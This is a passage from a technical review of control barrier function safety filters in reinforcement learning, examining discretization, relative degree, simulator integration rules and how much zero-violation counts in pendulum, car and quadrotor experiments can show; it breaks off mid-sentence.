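Emam and colleagues also use the continuous-time condition. They describe the agent's environment with Euler steps of length Δt and write that this approximation "has no effect on safety", which the barrier filter ensures separately. This is correct for the filter's constraint, which contains the derivative of h and no Euler step. However, the machine also holds each action for Δt, and the length of that hold does affect safety.

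The paper's statement about discretization leaves out a condition that appears in its description of the filter. According to that description, which cites a theorem from earlier work, the filter keeps the system safe between successive solutions if it runs often enough and certain functions satisfy Lipschitz conditions. The statement about discretization therefore holds only for a sufficiently small Δt, and the paper doesn't calculate how small Δt must be for its systems.

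If the policy's interval is too long, Emam and colleagues propose holding the policy's action and running the filter on it several times within the interval, each time with the current state. Suppose α = 2, the policy makes a decision every half second, and a cart is one metre from a wall. A filter that runs once per decision lets the cart drive at 2 metres per second, so it reaches the wall by the next decision. A filter that runs every hundredth of a second keeps lowering the speed, and the cart is still 36 centimetres away at the next decision, compared with 37 centimetres under a perfect continuous-time filter.

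They leave this design to future work, and it would complicate their learning method. The machine would execute 50 actions for each proposal, so the critic would no longer have a single executed action to evaluate. The derivative of the outcome with respect to the proposal would also have to pass through 50 quadratic programs and the motion between them. An algorithm that treats the layer as part of the environment needs no such change, because it stores only the proposal.

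Even a very fast filter can fail where the action has almost no immediate effect on the barrier function h. Brunke and colleagues demonstrated this for a system whose state is a position and a velocity and whose action is a force. Their safe set is an ellipse in these two quantities. The force immediately changes only the velocity, and at zero velocity a small change in velocity doesn't alter h to first order, so the action disappears from the continuous-time condition. The relative degree of h, the number of times it must be differentiated before the action appears, rises from one to two. The filter then passes any proposed action, even at the edge of the safe set, and the system holds that action for a full control interval.

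Their simulation used a linear model they had identified from a real quadrotor's flight data. The policy always proposed an action of −0.1, and the filter ran every millisecond. Near the states with zero velocity, the filter's output began to swing between −3.20 and 2.04, and the system left the safe set. Once the system is slightly outside the safe set, the filter must raise h at a required rate, but the action hardly affects h, so the filter has to apply a very large action. That action overshoots, and the cycle repeats.

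The same thing happened on a real Crazyflie drone that could move only vertically. The policy proposed a thrust 5 per cent below what hovering requires, and the filter, which ran every 0.167 seconds, was supposed to keep the falling drone off the floor. The corrected thrust swung between 14 per cent below hovering thrust and 37 per cent above it, and the drone left the safe set.

Brunke and colleagues tested three remedies on the drone:

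- They added a term to the filter's objective that favours a known safe action more strongly as the action's effect on h weakens. Some chattering remained, but the corrections shrank to at most 2 per cent of the drone's weight, and the drone stayed in the safe set.
- They rotated the ellipse, which moved the problematic states away from the drone's path. The drone ended up hovering inside the rotated set without any chattering.
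- They replaced the ellipse with five flat constraints, each of which the action always affects. The drone briefly left this smaller set but stayed inside the original one.

A one-step prediction would also reveal the danger, because the force has changed the velocity by the end of the interval. Brunke and colleagues mention this option but want to avoid the nonlinear constraint it can produce. This is less of a concern for an ellipse, because its barrier is concave and the constraint therefore stays convex under linear dynamics.

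Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, work out how a single held action takes such a system out of its safe set. Take a mass with position p, velocity v and acceleration u, and the barrier h = 1 − p² − 2v². The mass is at rest at p = −1, exactly on the boundary. The continuous-time condition accepts every u there. After one interval, the barrier value is

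h = uΔt² − (2 + Δt²/4) u²Δt²

For u = −1 and Δt = 0.1, h falls to −0.03. Every negative acceleration and every acceleration above about 0.5 takes the mass out of the set. At Δt = 0.01 the violation is a hundredth as large, but almost exactly the same actions cause one.

The paper shows that if the action always affects the state in the same way, every bounded safe set described by a single smooth barrier contains states where the action doesn't affect the barrier. This doesn't apply to a single integrator, whose action can push the state in every direction. Two overlapping barriers solve the problem if they have no such states in common, because the action then always affects at least one of them.

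### A limit on the sampling time

The same paper derives how short the interval has to be. The filter must keep the system in a smaller set, h ≥ d, so that it has a reserve d for the motion during each interval. For a barrier with continuous-time rate α, the limit is

Δt ≤ (1/L) ln(1 + α d L / (L_π M V))

V is the highest speed at which the state can change, and M bounds how strongly the action affects dh/dt. L and L_π bound how quickly the dynamics and the filtered controller, respectively, can change from one state to another. With several barriers, the smallest limit applies.

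For a cart with directly controlled speed, L goes to zero and the formula becomes Δt ≤ αd/(L_π M V). Near the wall, the filtered speed is αh, so L_π equals α, and M is 1. The bound then simplifies to Δt ≤ d/V, so the cart must not be able to cross its reserve within one interval. At 2 metres per second with a reserve of 5 centimetres, the filter has to run at least once every 25 milliseconds.

For other systems, the limit can be far stricter. Brunke and colleagues simulated the mass with two barriers and a filter that ran 10,000 times per second. The required reserves were only 0.0002 and 0.0007 on barriers with a maximum of 1, and the system stayed safe. At 100 times per second, the required reserves were so large that the filter's optimization problem had no solution. The system behaved almost the same at that rate without the reserves, but the theorem no longer guaranteed safety. With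 a single barrier, they found no workable reserve even at 10,000 runs per second, because the chattering makes L_π very large.

The constant L_π is a problem for reinforcement learning in general because each policy update may change it. Random exploration has no such constant, since two actions sampled in the same state can differ by the full action range.

Niu and colleagues don't need L_π, because they limit how far the state can move under any available action:

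‖s(t) − s(0)‖ ≤ (β/Θ)(exp(ΘΔt) − 1)

Here β is the highest speed of the state and Θ is a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. With β = 2 metres per second and Θ = 5 per second, the limit for a 0.1-second interval is 26 centimetres, although the system can cover at most 20 centimetres in that time. For a 0.5-second interval, the limit is about 4.5 metres, although the system can cover at most 1 metre. Long intervals therefore make the margin far larger than necessary.

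### Predicting the next state and adding a buffer

The discrete-time condition misses the path between decisions, and the continuous-time condition can miss what a held action does after the first instant. The zero-order barrier functions of Tan and colleagues address both problems. The filter predicts the state at the next decision from the continuous dynamics with the action held constant, and it requires a buffer δ on top of the usual condition. In the simplest case this is

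h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η) h(s_t) + δ

The buffer δ has to be at least the largest change in h during one interval, which is the steepest slope of h times the state's highest speed times Δt. If the predicted margin is at least δ, the margin can't be negative at any time during the interval. For the agent that drove through the post at 2 metres per second, δ is 20 centimetres, so the filter rejects a landing point 5 centimetres from the post's surface.

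The condition on the predicted state also depends on the action at some states where the continuous-time condition does not. For a mass with controlled acceleration, the action affects the predicted position through the term ½uΔt². Euler's method omits this term, so the prediction needs a more accurate integration rule. Tan and colleagues suggest linearizing the dynamics, integrating them numerically or running many simulations in parallel with different actions, and they add any prediction error to the buffer. They also allow h to depend on the action. In one simulation, a wheeled robot's risk of tipping over on uneven ground depended on the product of its commanded speed and turn rate, and the filter kept it from tipping.

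The printed condition is more cautious than the proof requires. A system that only just meets it settles at a margin of δ/η rather than δ, by the same arithmetic as for slack. With δ = 20 centimetres and η = 0.2, the filter pushes the agent back until it is one metre from the post. Running the filter faster barely reduces this distance if α stays the same, because δ and η shrink together. At 100 decisions per second, the agent still has to stay 90 centimetres away.

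A less restrictive version applies the ordinary discrete-time condition to the barrier h − δ. An agent that starts with a margin of at least δ then keeps at least that margin at every decision, which is all the proof requires, so it may approach to within 20 centimetres. A margin of 10 centimetres would also be enough, because every instant is at most half an interval from a decision and the agent can travel at most 10 centimetres in that time.

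In the paper's first example, a mass starts at 2 metres per second, the control interval is 0.1 seconds, and the barrier is the distance to a position limit. The theorem requires a buffer of at least 0.2, but the simulation used 0.01. The mass stayed safe, which supports the method in practice but doesn't test the guarantee.

### Policy, filter and physics rates

A simulated training run can have three different intervals: the time between the policy's proposed actions, the time between the filter's solutions, and the physics engine's time step. The barrier condition depends on the filter's interval, because each executed action lasts until the filter runs again. If the filter runs once per proposed action, the policy's and filter's intervals are equal.

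The physics step determines how accurately the simulator reproduces the motion and how often it can detect a collision. At 2 metres per second and a step of 0.005 seconds, the simulator checks the agent's position every centimetre and would detect the collision with the post. With a single 0.1-second step per decision, it would place the agent beyond the post and record no violation.

Yang and colleagues use the symbol Δt in more than one of these senses. They introduce it as the time for which the system holds an input constant. After the theorem, they write that continuous-time barrier tools can be applied directly when Δt is small enough, typically at most 0.01 seconds, and they base this value on the physics engine's stability and computing time. For the humanoid robot, they give Δt as 0.005 seconds but run the policy every 0.02 seconds.

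The theorem's Δt is the time between two filter solutions, because the proof takes one Euler step at constant velocity and assumes that the filter chooses a new velocity before the next step. The paper doesn't give a separate rate for the humanoid's filter, but its printed algorithm runs the filter once for each policy output. If the humanoid's filter runs this way, Δt is 0.02 seconds, which is twice the upper end of the range the paper calls typical and four times the physics step.

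The error term is roughly proportional to the control interval, so using the physics step instead would understate it by a factor of four. For the robot in the circle, the error would be given as 1.25 millimetres instead of 5, a difference that hardly matters for a humanoid. The assumption that the action sets the velocity matters more. The humanoid's policy outputs target positions for twelve leg joints, and the body's velocity depends on the steps its legs take as a result. If the robot took 0.2 seconds to slow steadily from 1 metre per second to a stop, it would travel 10 centimetres after the filter had chosen a velocity of zero, and the theorem has no term for that distance.

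## How the simulator's integration rule enters the guarantee

A simulator computes the next state from the current state and action using a formula called an integration rule. Gym, the library of simulated tasks that Cheng and colleagues used for their pendulum, applies this rule once per decision. The rule therefore determines how much a motor torque can change the pendulum's angle within one control interval, and whether a one-step check on the angle can work.

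### The pendulum and its equations

The pendulum is a rod that turns about one end, and the agent has to hold it upright by applying a torque u. Let θ be the angle from upright in radians and ω the angular velocity. Cheng and colleagues define the true system by

ω_{t+1} = ω_t + a_t Δt

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + ω_t Δt + a_t Δt²

where a_t = (3g/2l) sin θ_t + (3/ml²) u_t is the angular acceleration due to gravity and the motor. The mass m and the length l are both 1, the torque lies between −15 and 15, and the safe region is −1 ≤ θ ≤ 1, or about 57 degrees either side of upright. The nominal model has a mass and length of 1.4.

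The paper doesn't state the step size. Hamilton (2020) modified the published code, and *A Brief Look into How Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods Compare to "Unsafe" Methods* gives Δt = 0.05 seconds and g = 10 for the same Gym task. A re-implementation by Google (2020) uses the same two values. The Farama Foundation's documentation of the task gives an episode length of 200 steps, so an episode lasts ten seconds at this step size.

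Cheng and colleagues don't give the barrier's coefficients either. The simplest affine barriers for this region are h = 1 − θ and h = 1 + θ, which don't include velocity. The calculations below use these two barriers with Δt = 0.05 and, where needed, η = 0.2. The results follow from the equations in the paper but are not reported there, and a barrier that includes velocity would change them.

The torque limit of 15 differs from the standard task's. Gym's *Pendulum* documentation gives a limit of 2, which produces an acceleration of up to 6 radians per second squared. Gravity produces 15 sin θ, so the standard motor can't hold the pendulum beyond about 0.41 radians. With a limit of 15, the motor can produce up to 45, compared with 12.6 from gravity at the edge of the safe region.

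### One torque, three next angles

The Gym code reproduced in *OpenAI Pendulum-v0* updates the velocity first, then changes the angle by the new velocity times Δt, a rule called semi-implicit Euler. Because the new velocity already includes the effect of the torque u, the torque changes the next angle by 3uΔt².

This is how a pendulum would move if the motor delivered its whole push at the start of the interval and the pendulum then coasted. A motor that holds its torque speeds the pendulum up gradually. If the acceleration is constant, the added velocity averages half its final value over the interval, so the torque changes the angle by half as much. The explicit Euler rule updates the angle using the old velocity, so the torque doesn't affect the angle in that step.

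| Integration rule | Next angle | Effect of full torque on the next angle |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | θ + ωΔt | 0 |
| Constant acceleration | θ + ωΔt + ½aΔt² | 0.056 rad |
| Gym (semi-implicit Euler) | θ + ωΔt + aΔt² | 0.1125 rad |

(A real pendulum's acceleration changes slightly during the interval because gravity's effect depends on the angle, but this hardly matters over 0.05 seconds.)

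Over longer times, the rules nearly agree. After ten steps of constant acceleration from rest, the pendulum has moved by 45, 50 and 55 times aΔt² respectively. Over that half second, the first and last results each differ from the middle one by only a tenth, but a barrier filter looks one step ahead, where the relative disagreement is largest.

Explicit Euler adds energy to an oscillating system. For small swings about the hanging position, it would increase the pendulum's energy by almost 4 per cent at every step. Gym uses semi-implicit Euler, which avoids this steady growth and is therefore a sensible rule for simulating a pendulum. However, it gives the motor twice its real one-step effect on the angle.

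### Why the rule fixes the relative degree

In continuous time, the angle has relative degree two because torque changes the acceleration, which must be integrated twice to give the angle. Explicit Euler preserves this, so an action first affects the angle two steps later. For h = 1 − θ, the filter's constraint therefore doesn't contain the action. If the pendulum is moving too fast to satisfy the constraint, every torque needs the same slack, so the quadratic program would leave the proposed torque unchanged and the filter would never intervene.

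Under Gym's rule, the angle has relative degree one. The change in angle is exactly ω_{t+1}Δt, so the barrier condition becomes a speed limit:

ω_{t+1} ≤ η h(s_t) / Δt

The simulated pendulum thus resembles the cart whose agent sets its speed directly, except that the motor can change the pendulum's speed by only a limited amount per step. With η = 0.2, that amount is enough to keep the pendulum within its speed limit. If the pendulum approaches the boundary at that limit, the limit falls each step by 0.8 radians per second for each radian of margin, or by at most 1.6 anywhere in the safe region. Full torque can reduce the velocity by at least 1.62 per step, even against gravity. A filter with the correct mass and length can therefore keep a simulated pendulum inside the safe region if the pendulum starts slowly enough.

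A real pendulum doesn't have this protection. Suppose it is at θ = 1 and moving outwards at 0.8 radians per second. In Gym, a torque of about −9.5 brings the new velocity to zero, and the pendulum stays at 1. No torque can keep a real pendulum inside the boundary for the whole interval, because it is already moving outwards. The same torque would stop it by the end of the interval, but 0.02 radians past the boundary. A torque of about −14.9 would return it to θ = 1 by the next decision, after an excursion of 0.01 radians, and it would then be moving inwards at 0.8 radians per second.

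### A residual that depends on the action

The nominal model also has the wrong torque gain. With a mass and length of 1.4, the factor 3/ml² is 3/2.744, or about 1.09, and its true value is 3. The filter therefore predicts that full torque will move the next angle by 0.041 radians, when in the simulator it moves it by 0.1125. If the nominal model uses the same update rule, the residual in the angle is

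d = (4.29 sin θ + 1.91 u) Δt²

Cheng and colleagues write the residual in their theory as d(s), a function of the state alone. This includes the gravity term, which here is at most 0.009 radians within the safe region, but leaves out the torque term, which can reach 0.072 radians, about eight times as much.

The torque determines whether the error is dangerous. Near the upper limit, the error is on the safe side if d is negative, which at θ = 1 requires an inward torque stronger than about 1.9. For a pendulum at rest there, the nominal model requires an inward torque of at least 8.2, although 4.2 would hold it. The pendulum then moves 0.03 radians further in than the filter predicted.

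When the filter permits an outward torque, its prediction error can let the pendulum leave the safe region. Suppose the pendulum is at 0.95 radians and moving inwards at 1 radian per second. The filter predicts that an outward torque of 14 will take it to 0.96, which meets the barrier condition, but in the simulator it reaches 1.035, outside the safe region.

Errors on the safe side can also lead to unsafe ones. An inward correction that is too strong gives the pendulum an inward velocity, so the filter permits a large outward torque at the next decision. Suppose the policy always proposes full outward torque, and the filter uses the nominal model with no learned residual or uncertainty margin. Starting upright and at rest, the pendulum swings outward in jerks, passes the limit at the fourteenth decision, after 0.7 seconds, and gets about 0.07 radians beyond it within the next half-second.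 With the correct mass and length, the pendulum stays within the limit under the same policy and filter.

Cheng and colleagues report no exits in their pendulum runs, so this simplified filter can't fully describe what they ran. A milder policy, a wide uncertainty margin, or a velocity term in the barrier may have prevented exits.

An uncertainty margin would have to be about 0.08 radians to cover the whole error at full torque, which is twice the effect the nominal model predicts for full torque. With that margin, the filter would have no permissible torque for a pendulum at rest within about 0.28 radians of either limit, and would have to use slack even though the real motor is easily strong enough.

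Learning the residual from data can make matters worse, because the filter influences which data the agent collects. Near the upper limit, the data may consist mostly of strong inward corrections. At θ = 1 with a torque of −8.2, the measured residual is −0.030 radians. A Gaussian process that takes only the state as input would represent this residual as an inward push that occurs at θ = 1 whatever the torque. Once the Gaussian process's uncertainty was small, the filter would include that push in its prediction and permit an outward torque of up to 2.8. A torque of 2.8 would move the pendulum 0.053 radians out of the safe region in one step.

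The remedy is to learn the effect of the action as well, as Dhiman and colleagues and Kushwaha and Biron do. Two records with different torques at the same angle and velocity are enough to determine the true gain, because subtracting one from the other cancels everything else.

### When the filter and the simulator share a formula

The simulator's update equations are the simulated pendulum's true dynamics, not an approximation of continuous motion, so there is no position between decisions that could lie outside the safe region. If the filter predicts with the same equations, its only errors come from using the wrong mass and length. Its discretization error is zero by construction, regardless of the number of episodes or random seeds.

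Such an experiment can still test whether the quadratic program finds solutions, how much slack it needs, and how the learning algorithm handles corrected actions. But a run without violations is no evidence that the one-step prediction would be accurate for a real machine with the same mass, length and motor. A Gaussian process also can't learn the discretization error in training, because the recorded transitions don't contain it.

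The simplest way to expose the error is to divide each control interval into smaller physics steps while holding the torque constant. With N steps of Gym's rule per interval, a constant acceleration changes the angle by

aΔt² (N + 1) / 2N

For full torque, this is 0.1125 radians with one step, 0.062 with ten and 0.057 with fifty, so ten steps remove about nine-tenths of the excess. In the earlier example, with the pendulum at θ = 1 and moving outwards at 0.8 radians per second, a filter that still predicted with a single step would choose a torque of −9.5, and the simulator would place the pendulum at 1.018 instead of 1. The filter has to keep its original interval for this test, because shortening the interval for both the filter and the simulator would make them share a formula again and hide the error.

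The simulator should also record the smallest barrier value over all physics steps, because the states at the decision instants can miss a violation. With a torque of −14.9 in the same example, those states would show no violation.

Some existing software makes this separation easier. According to the project description reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, safe-control-gym, a set of simulated control tasks, provides symbolic models and typically runs its physics engine at a much finer step than comparable projects. A filter could predict with the symbolic model while the engine produces the motion. A different integrator would serve the same purpose. MushroomRL's pendulum code, *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.inverted_pendulum*, imports SciPy's odeint, a solver that chooses its own internal step sizes to keep numerical error small.

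A real machine is the strictest test, but it also adds friction, delays and sensor noise. If a filter succeeds in Gym and then fails on hardware, the cause could be any of these or the integration rule. Testing in a finer simulation first isolates the effect of the integration rule.

### Restoring authority over the angle

A barrier that includes velocity responds to torque within one step under every integration rule. For the upper limit, one such barrier is

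h_τ = 1 − θ − τω

where τ is a time in seconds. With τ = 0.2, the condition h_τ ≥ 0 limits the outward velocity to five times the remaining angle per second. The barrier is still affine, so it fits the quadratic program of Cheng and colleagues. Full torque now changes the barrier value by 0.45 under explicit Euler, 0.51 with constant acceleration and 0.56 under Gym's rule. The choice of rule alters the motor's effect by about 11 per cent either way, where before it made the difference between double the effect and none.

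If the pendulum starts inside the limit and h_τ is non-negative at every decision, the angle is inside the limit at every decision. The angle left before the limit shrinks per interval by at most 25 per cent under explicit Euler, 22 per cent under constant acceleration and 20 per cent under Gym's rule. The motor must be strong enough to keep h_τ non-negative. In continuous time, a torque limit of 15 is enough for any τ above about 0.19 seconds. A smaller τ would let the pendulum approach the limit too fast for the motor to stop it in time.

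Brunke and colleagues give the general construction for continuous time, called a higher-order barrier function. The designer adds a multiple of the original barrier to its time derivative, treats the sum as a new barrier, and repeats the process until the action appears in the time derivative of the latest barrier. For the pendulum, one round gives γ(1 − θ) − ω, which is γ times h_τ with τ = 1/γ. The construction assumes that the relative degree is the same everywhere. This holds for the pendulum's angle, because the torque gain is 3 in every state, but not for the elliptical safe sets that caused chattering in the drone experiments.

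Looking two steps ahead leads to nearly the same place. Define a new barrier as the amount by which the next state exceeds the one-step requirement:

ψ(s_t) = h(s_{t+1}) − (1 − η) h(s_t)

Under explicit Euler, the next angle doesn't depend on the current torque, so ψ is a function of the state alone. For h = 1 − θ, ψ equals ηh − ωΔt, which is η times the velocity barrier h − τω, where τ = Δt/η. With η = 0.2 and Δt = 0.05, τ is 0.25 seconds. Applying the barrier condition to ψ constrains the angle two steps ahead, which the current torque affects.

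Under the other two rules, the angle two steps ahead also depends on the next action, so the filter must plan both actions together. The predictive filter of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues plans twenty steps ahead, which is 0.4 seconds at 50 decisions per second. Over twenty steps of constant acceleration, Gym's rule and the exact motion differ by only 5 per cent, so a long horizon makes the filter's estimate of its control authority much less sensitive to the rule.

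None of these barriers corrects a wrong torque gain. With the nominal mass and length, the true effect of a torque on h_τ is still 2.7 times the predicted effect, and a filter can permit an outward torque that is too strong.

Designers of more complicated robots may have to choose the level at which the filter acts. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) formulates the quadratic program in terms of acceleration for legged robots and robot arms. Position limits have relative degree two in these machines, so acceleration is the first derivative of position that the motors can change directly.

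The action may have too little influence even on a velocity barrier. Kushwaha and Biron put speed limits on simulated walking and running robots, whose joint torques affect the body's speed through the legs and their contact with the ground. The filter often needed slack, and they attribute its limited effect partly to a mismatch in relative degree and partly to large errors in their linear model. They propose trying higher-order and multi-step barriers on these robots next.

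## What the training experiments measured

Experiments on safety during training count how often a learning system leaves its safe set. In most of the simulated experiments described here, at least one filtered learner never left it. Both experiments that trained a real machine under a barrier filter recorded violations.

### Simulated tasks without a recorded violation

Cheng and colleagues combined their discrete-time barrier layer with two learning algorithms, TRPO and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), and ran both algorithms without the layer for comparison. They plotted the largest angle reached in each pendulum episode. The pendulum never passed the limit of 1 radian when either algorithm used the layer, but both algorithms violated the limit severely while learning without it.

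A plot shows the pendulum's motion in a representative trial. Under the first policy, the pendulum went to the edge of the safe region and stayed there, because the policy was poor and the layer corrected it no more than necessary. Under the last policy, the pendulum quickly reached the upright position and the layer made no corrections. The experiment therefore tested the layer in the early episodes but mainly the policy in the late ones, so a total that counts all episodes equally overstates how thoroughly the layer was tested.

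The second task involved a line of five cars in congested traffic. The agent controlled the fourth car's acceleration and had to save fuel, while the safety layer had to keep at least 2 metres between cars. The layer's nominal model omitted drag and described the neighbouring drivers inaccurately, and the simulation added Gaussian noise to every car's acceleration. No gap fell below 2 metres with the layer, whereas almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training.

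The reward penalised gaps of 3 metres or less, so the unfiltered learners were also trained to avoid collisions. By the printed formula, the penalty is about 167 per step at 3 metres and 250 at 2 metres. DDPG with the layer never found a good policy but still kept a safe distance, which is the clearest evidence that safety didn't depend on successful learning. However, Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so even a perfect model could only make a violation unlikely.

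Emam and colleagues used the continuous-time barrier condition with a Gaussian process. They report no violations for a wheeled robot among round obstacles or for their own version of the five-car task, with ten random seeds per method. Their baseline with Cheng and colleagues' correction network used the same continuous-time filter, so the experiment compares how fast the methods learned but doesn't show whether continuous-time or discrete-time barriers are safer.

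The wheeled robot is also an easy test of the control interval, because it moves in a straight line during each Euler step that Emam and colleagues describe. As with the round pillar earlier, the continuous-time condition therefore keeps the robot out of the obstacles whenever αΔt is at most 1 and the disturbance stays within its predicted range. The geometry leads us to expect zero violations, so that result is little evidence about tasks with curved paths.

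In the five-car task, the agent affects the gap only through acceleration, so Emam and colleagues built a barrier from the gap and its rate of change. They present these results without a proof and leave the theory to later work, so the evidence for safety in that task is only experimental.

### How much a count of zero can show

Suppose every episode has the same probability p of a violation, and the episodes are independent. The chance of seeing no violation in N episodes is (1 − p)^N. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

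p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

If a training run has n episodes and no violations, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 200 episodes without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 episodes without a violation.

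The probability of a violation probably changes during training, because the policy and the learned model both change. If the episodes are still independent, the limit applies to the average probability. An average of 3/N over N episodes means three expected violations in the whole run, though about one run in twenty would still have none. All three could occur in the first few episodes, when the policy is worst.

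A claim about the entire learning process concerns whole training runs, so N should be the number of runs. Ten runs without a violation put an upper limit of 26 per cent on the chance that the next run contains one. (The 3/N rule, which is less accurate for small N, gives 30 per cent.) Emam and colleagues made 40 runs per task across four methods that all used the same barrier condition. If those runs count as independent, the limit is about 7 per cent. Cheng and colleagues don't state how many runs they made, and if they made only one, the limit would be 95 per cent.

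Counting episodes instead of runs gives a much lower limit, but episodes from one run aren't independent. They share a policy that changes gradually and a Gaussian process whose errors persist until the next refit, so a thousand episodes may amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

The 3/N rule also covers only the conditions the experimenter sampled from. More episodes in the same simulator give a tighter limit for that simulator, but they can't reveal an integration error that the filter and the simulator share.

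### When the filtered learners failed

Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan compared their disturbance observer with their own implementation of Cheng and colleagues' Gaussian-process method. They ran both filters with soft actor-critic. The first task, adapted from one Emam and colleagues used, involved a wheeled robot on slippery ground. The violation rate was zero throughout 200 training episodes with the observer, while with the Gaussian process it was 12 per cent in the first 50 episodes, then 6, 2 and zero per cent in the next three blocks of 50.

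Emam and colleagues had seen no violations with a Gaussian process on a similar robot. The disturbance, the barrier and the implementation all differed between the two studies, so the results don't identify the cause of the discrepancy. They do show that zero violations in one implementation doesn't guarantee zero in another that uses the same kind of model.

The printed barrier formula compares the robot's distance from the origin with the obstacle's distance from the origin, so a robot 2 metres east of the origin would be inside an obstacle 2 metres west of it. This is probably a misprint for the distance between robot and obstacle. But the barrier also defines a violation, so without the correct formula it is unclear what the experiments counted as one.

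The second task was harder. A simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane had to follow a path while staying within a circle of radius 0.85 metres, and each of its two rotors could produce at most 2 newtons of thrust. These are the violation rates during training:

| Training episodes | Observer | Gaussian process | Gaussian process, pre-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 15.8% | 91.4% | 30.8% |
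| 501–1,000 | 2.6% | 79.6% | 22.8% |
| 1,001–1,500 | 0.2% | 59.8% | 20.0% |
| 1,501–2,000 | 0.0% | 40.4% | 7.8% |

The observer doesn't learn between episodes, so its filter was no better in episode 2,000 than in episode 1. The fall from 15.8 per cent to zero must have come from the policy, which learned to avoid the states where the filter failed. A safety filter should work whatever the policy proposes, so the first row is the most informative about the filter.

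The last column supports this reading. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan first trained a policy on the nominal dynamics, then started the Gaussian-process method from it. The method was the same but the policy proposed better actions, and the violation rate in the first 500 episodes fell from 91.4 to 30.8 per cent.

They attribute the observer's violations to the barrier function, which they chose by intuition. It may not have been valid given the thrust limits and disturbances, and they acknowledge that an invalid barrier function loses the rigorous guarantee. Kushwaha and Biron's discrete-time Koopman filter (2026) had a related problem on simulated walking and running robots, where it often needed slack and had only a limited effect.

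Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan attribute the early violations with the Gaussian process to error bounds that were too narrow when data were scarce. Yet in their introduction they warn of the opposite problem, that filters based on learned models are too cautious before they have enough data. Either can happen, because the filter is too cautious if the designer's initial guess at σ₀, the typical size of the residual, is too large, and allows crashes if the guess is too small. The high early violation rates suggest the guess was too small here, although an invalid barrier may have contributed.

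The observer also made learning faster. On the wheeled robot, its policy converged within 60 episodes, while the Gaussian-process method needed at least 90. In most quadrotor trials, the Gaussian-process method did not find an equally good policy within 6,000 episodes. It also took at least about three times as much computing time per thousand steps.

The learning curves average five training runs, but the violation rates may come from only one. Every rate for the quadrotor corresponds to a whole number of episodes out of 500, such as 79 for 15.8 per cent, and every rate for the wheeled robot to a whole number out of 50. Averages over five runs would rarely all correspond to whole numbers of episodes. If the wheeled robot's violation rate of zero comes from one run of 200 episodes, the 3/N rule gives an upper limit of 1.5 per cent per episode on the true rate, assuming the episodes are independent.

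### Implicit safe sets

The filters described so far need equations that are linear in the action. In *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and Liu (2022) instead use a black-box model, such as a simulator that returns the next state for any state and action. They report zero violations during training on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with obstacles. The agents earned 95 per cent (± 9) of the reward of leading safe reinforcement learning methods.

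Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the method in more detail and extend it to longer control intervals. It uses a "safety index", a close relative of a barrier function with the opposite sign. For a robot at distance d from an obstacle, the corresponding barrier function is

h = d − d_min − σ + k ḋ

Here d_min is the smallest permitted distance, ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes, k is a weight in seconds, and σ is an extra margin. Like the velocity term in the pendulum barrier h_τ, the term k ḋ is negative during an approach, so a faster robot has to start slowing down earlier.

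The filter accepts an action if

h(s_{t+1}) ≥ min(h(s_t) + c, 0)

where c is the improvement required per step. From a safe state, the next state only has to be safe, as with a decay parameter of 1. From an unsafe state, h has to rise by at least c per step until it reaches zero. The design rule for intervals close to zero sets c = 0, which doesn't guarantee that an unsafe robot returns to safety. For longer intervals, c is a positive constant times |cos β|, where β is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the obstacle. This requirement vanishes when the robot moves at right angles to that direction. An extra rule therefore makes an unsafe robot speed up or turn, so that it doesn't circle the obstacle at a constant distance.

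Without equations, the filter has to find a nearby safe action by trial and error in the simulator. It can sample actions until one passes the test, then search along the line between that action and the policy's proposal. The search doubles its step length until the result switches between safe and unsafe, then locates the boundary by repeated halving. Zhao and colleagues prove that the search ends after finitely many steps whenever a safe action exists. The action it returns may be only a locally closest safe action to the proposal.

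The filter needs a model that it can repeatedly reset to the current state and advance by one step. A real machine can't be rewound, so a filter running on one needs an accurate simulator or a learned model. If the filter uses the same simulator that trains the agent, zero violations show that the index and the search work, but not how well the filter performs when its model is wrong.

The earlier version of the method assumed a sampling time close to zero. Zhao and colleagues warn that a control that is safe in continuous time can violate the constraint in discrete time, and they give a toy example. Their revised design rule assumes the robot holds its acceleration and turn rate constant during each step. The margin σ must exceed the largest distance the robot can lose in one step, which is 10 centimetres for a robot approaching at up to 1 metre per second with 0.1-second steps. A second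 condition ensures the robot can accelerate hard enough to meet the required improvement.

The margin also helps between decisions, which the theorem doesn't cover. If the robot is approaching an obstacle when it chooses an action, h ≥ 0 means it is at least d_min + σ away. It can't get σ closer within one interval, so it stays outside d_min the whole time.

The proof also limits the interval itself:

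a_min/2 + v_max/(4Δt) > (a_m + v_max w_m)(w_m − a_min/v_max) Δt

Here v_max is the top speed, a_min the strongest braking (a negative number), a_m the largest acceleration in either direction, and w_m the largest turn rate. For a robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second, accelerations up to 1 metre per second squared and turn rates up to 1 radian per second, Δt must be below about 0.19 seconds. If the robot can turn at up to 3 radians per second, the limit drops to about 0.11 seconds. Faster turning bends the path more within one step, so a prediction based on the first few derivatives becomes less accurate.

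The theorem covers only collision avoidance in a plane, with at most one obstacle close enough to matter at a time. It also assumes that the robot can produce any combination of acceleration and turn rate within its limits. Under these conditions, it gives an explicit bound on the control interval.

### Learned certificates

The agent in Luo and Ma's *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) starts with a safe policy that earns almost no reward, and is given no nominal model or barrier function. It then repeatedly collects data, fits a model, trains a barrier certificate and improves the policy. A barrier certificate plays the same role as a barrier function but certifies one particular policy.

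The certificate is a neural network f inside a fixed formula:

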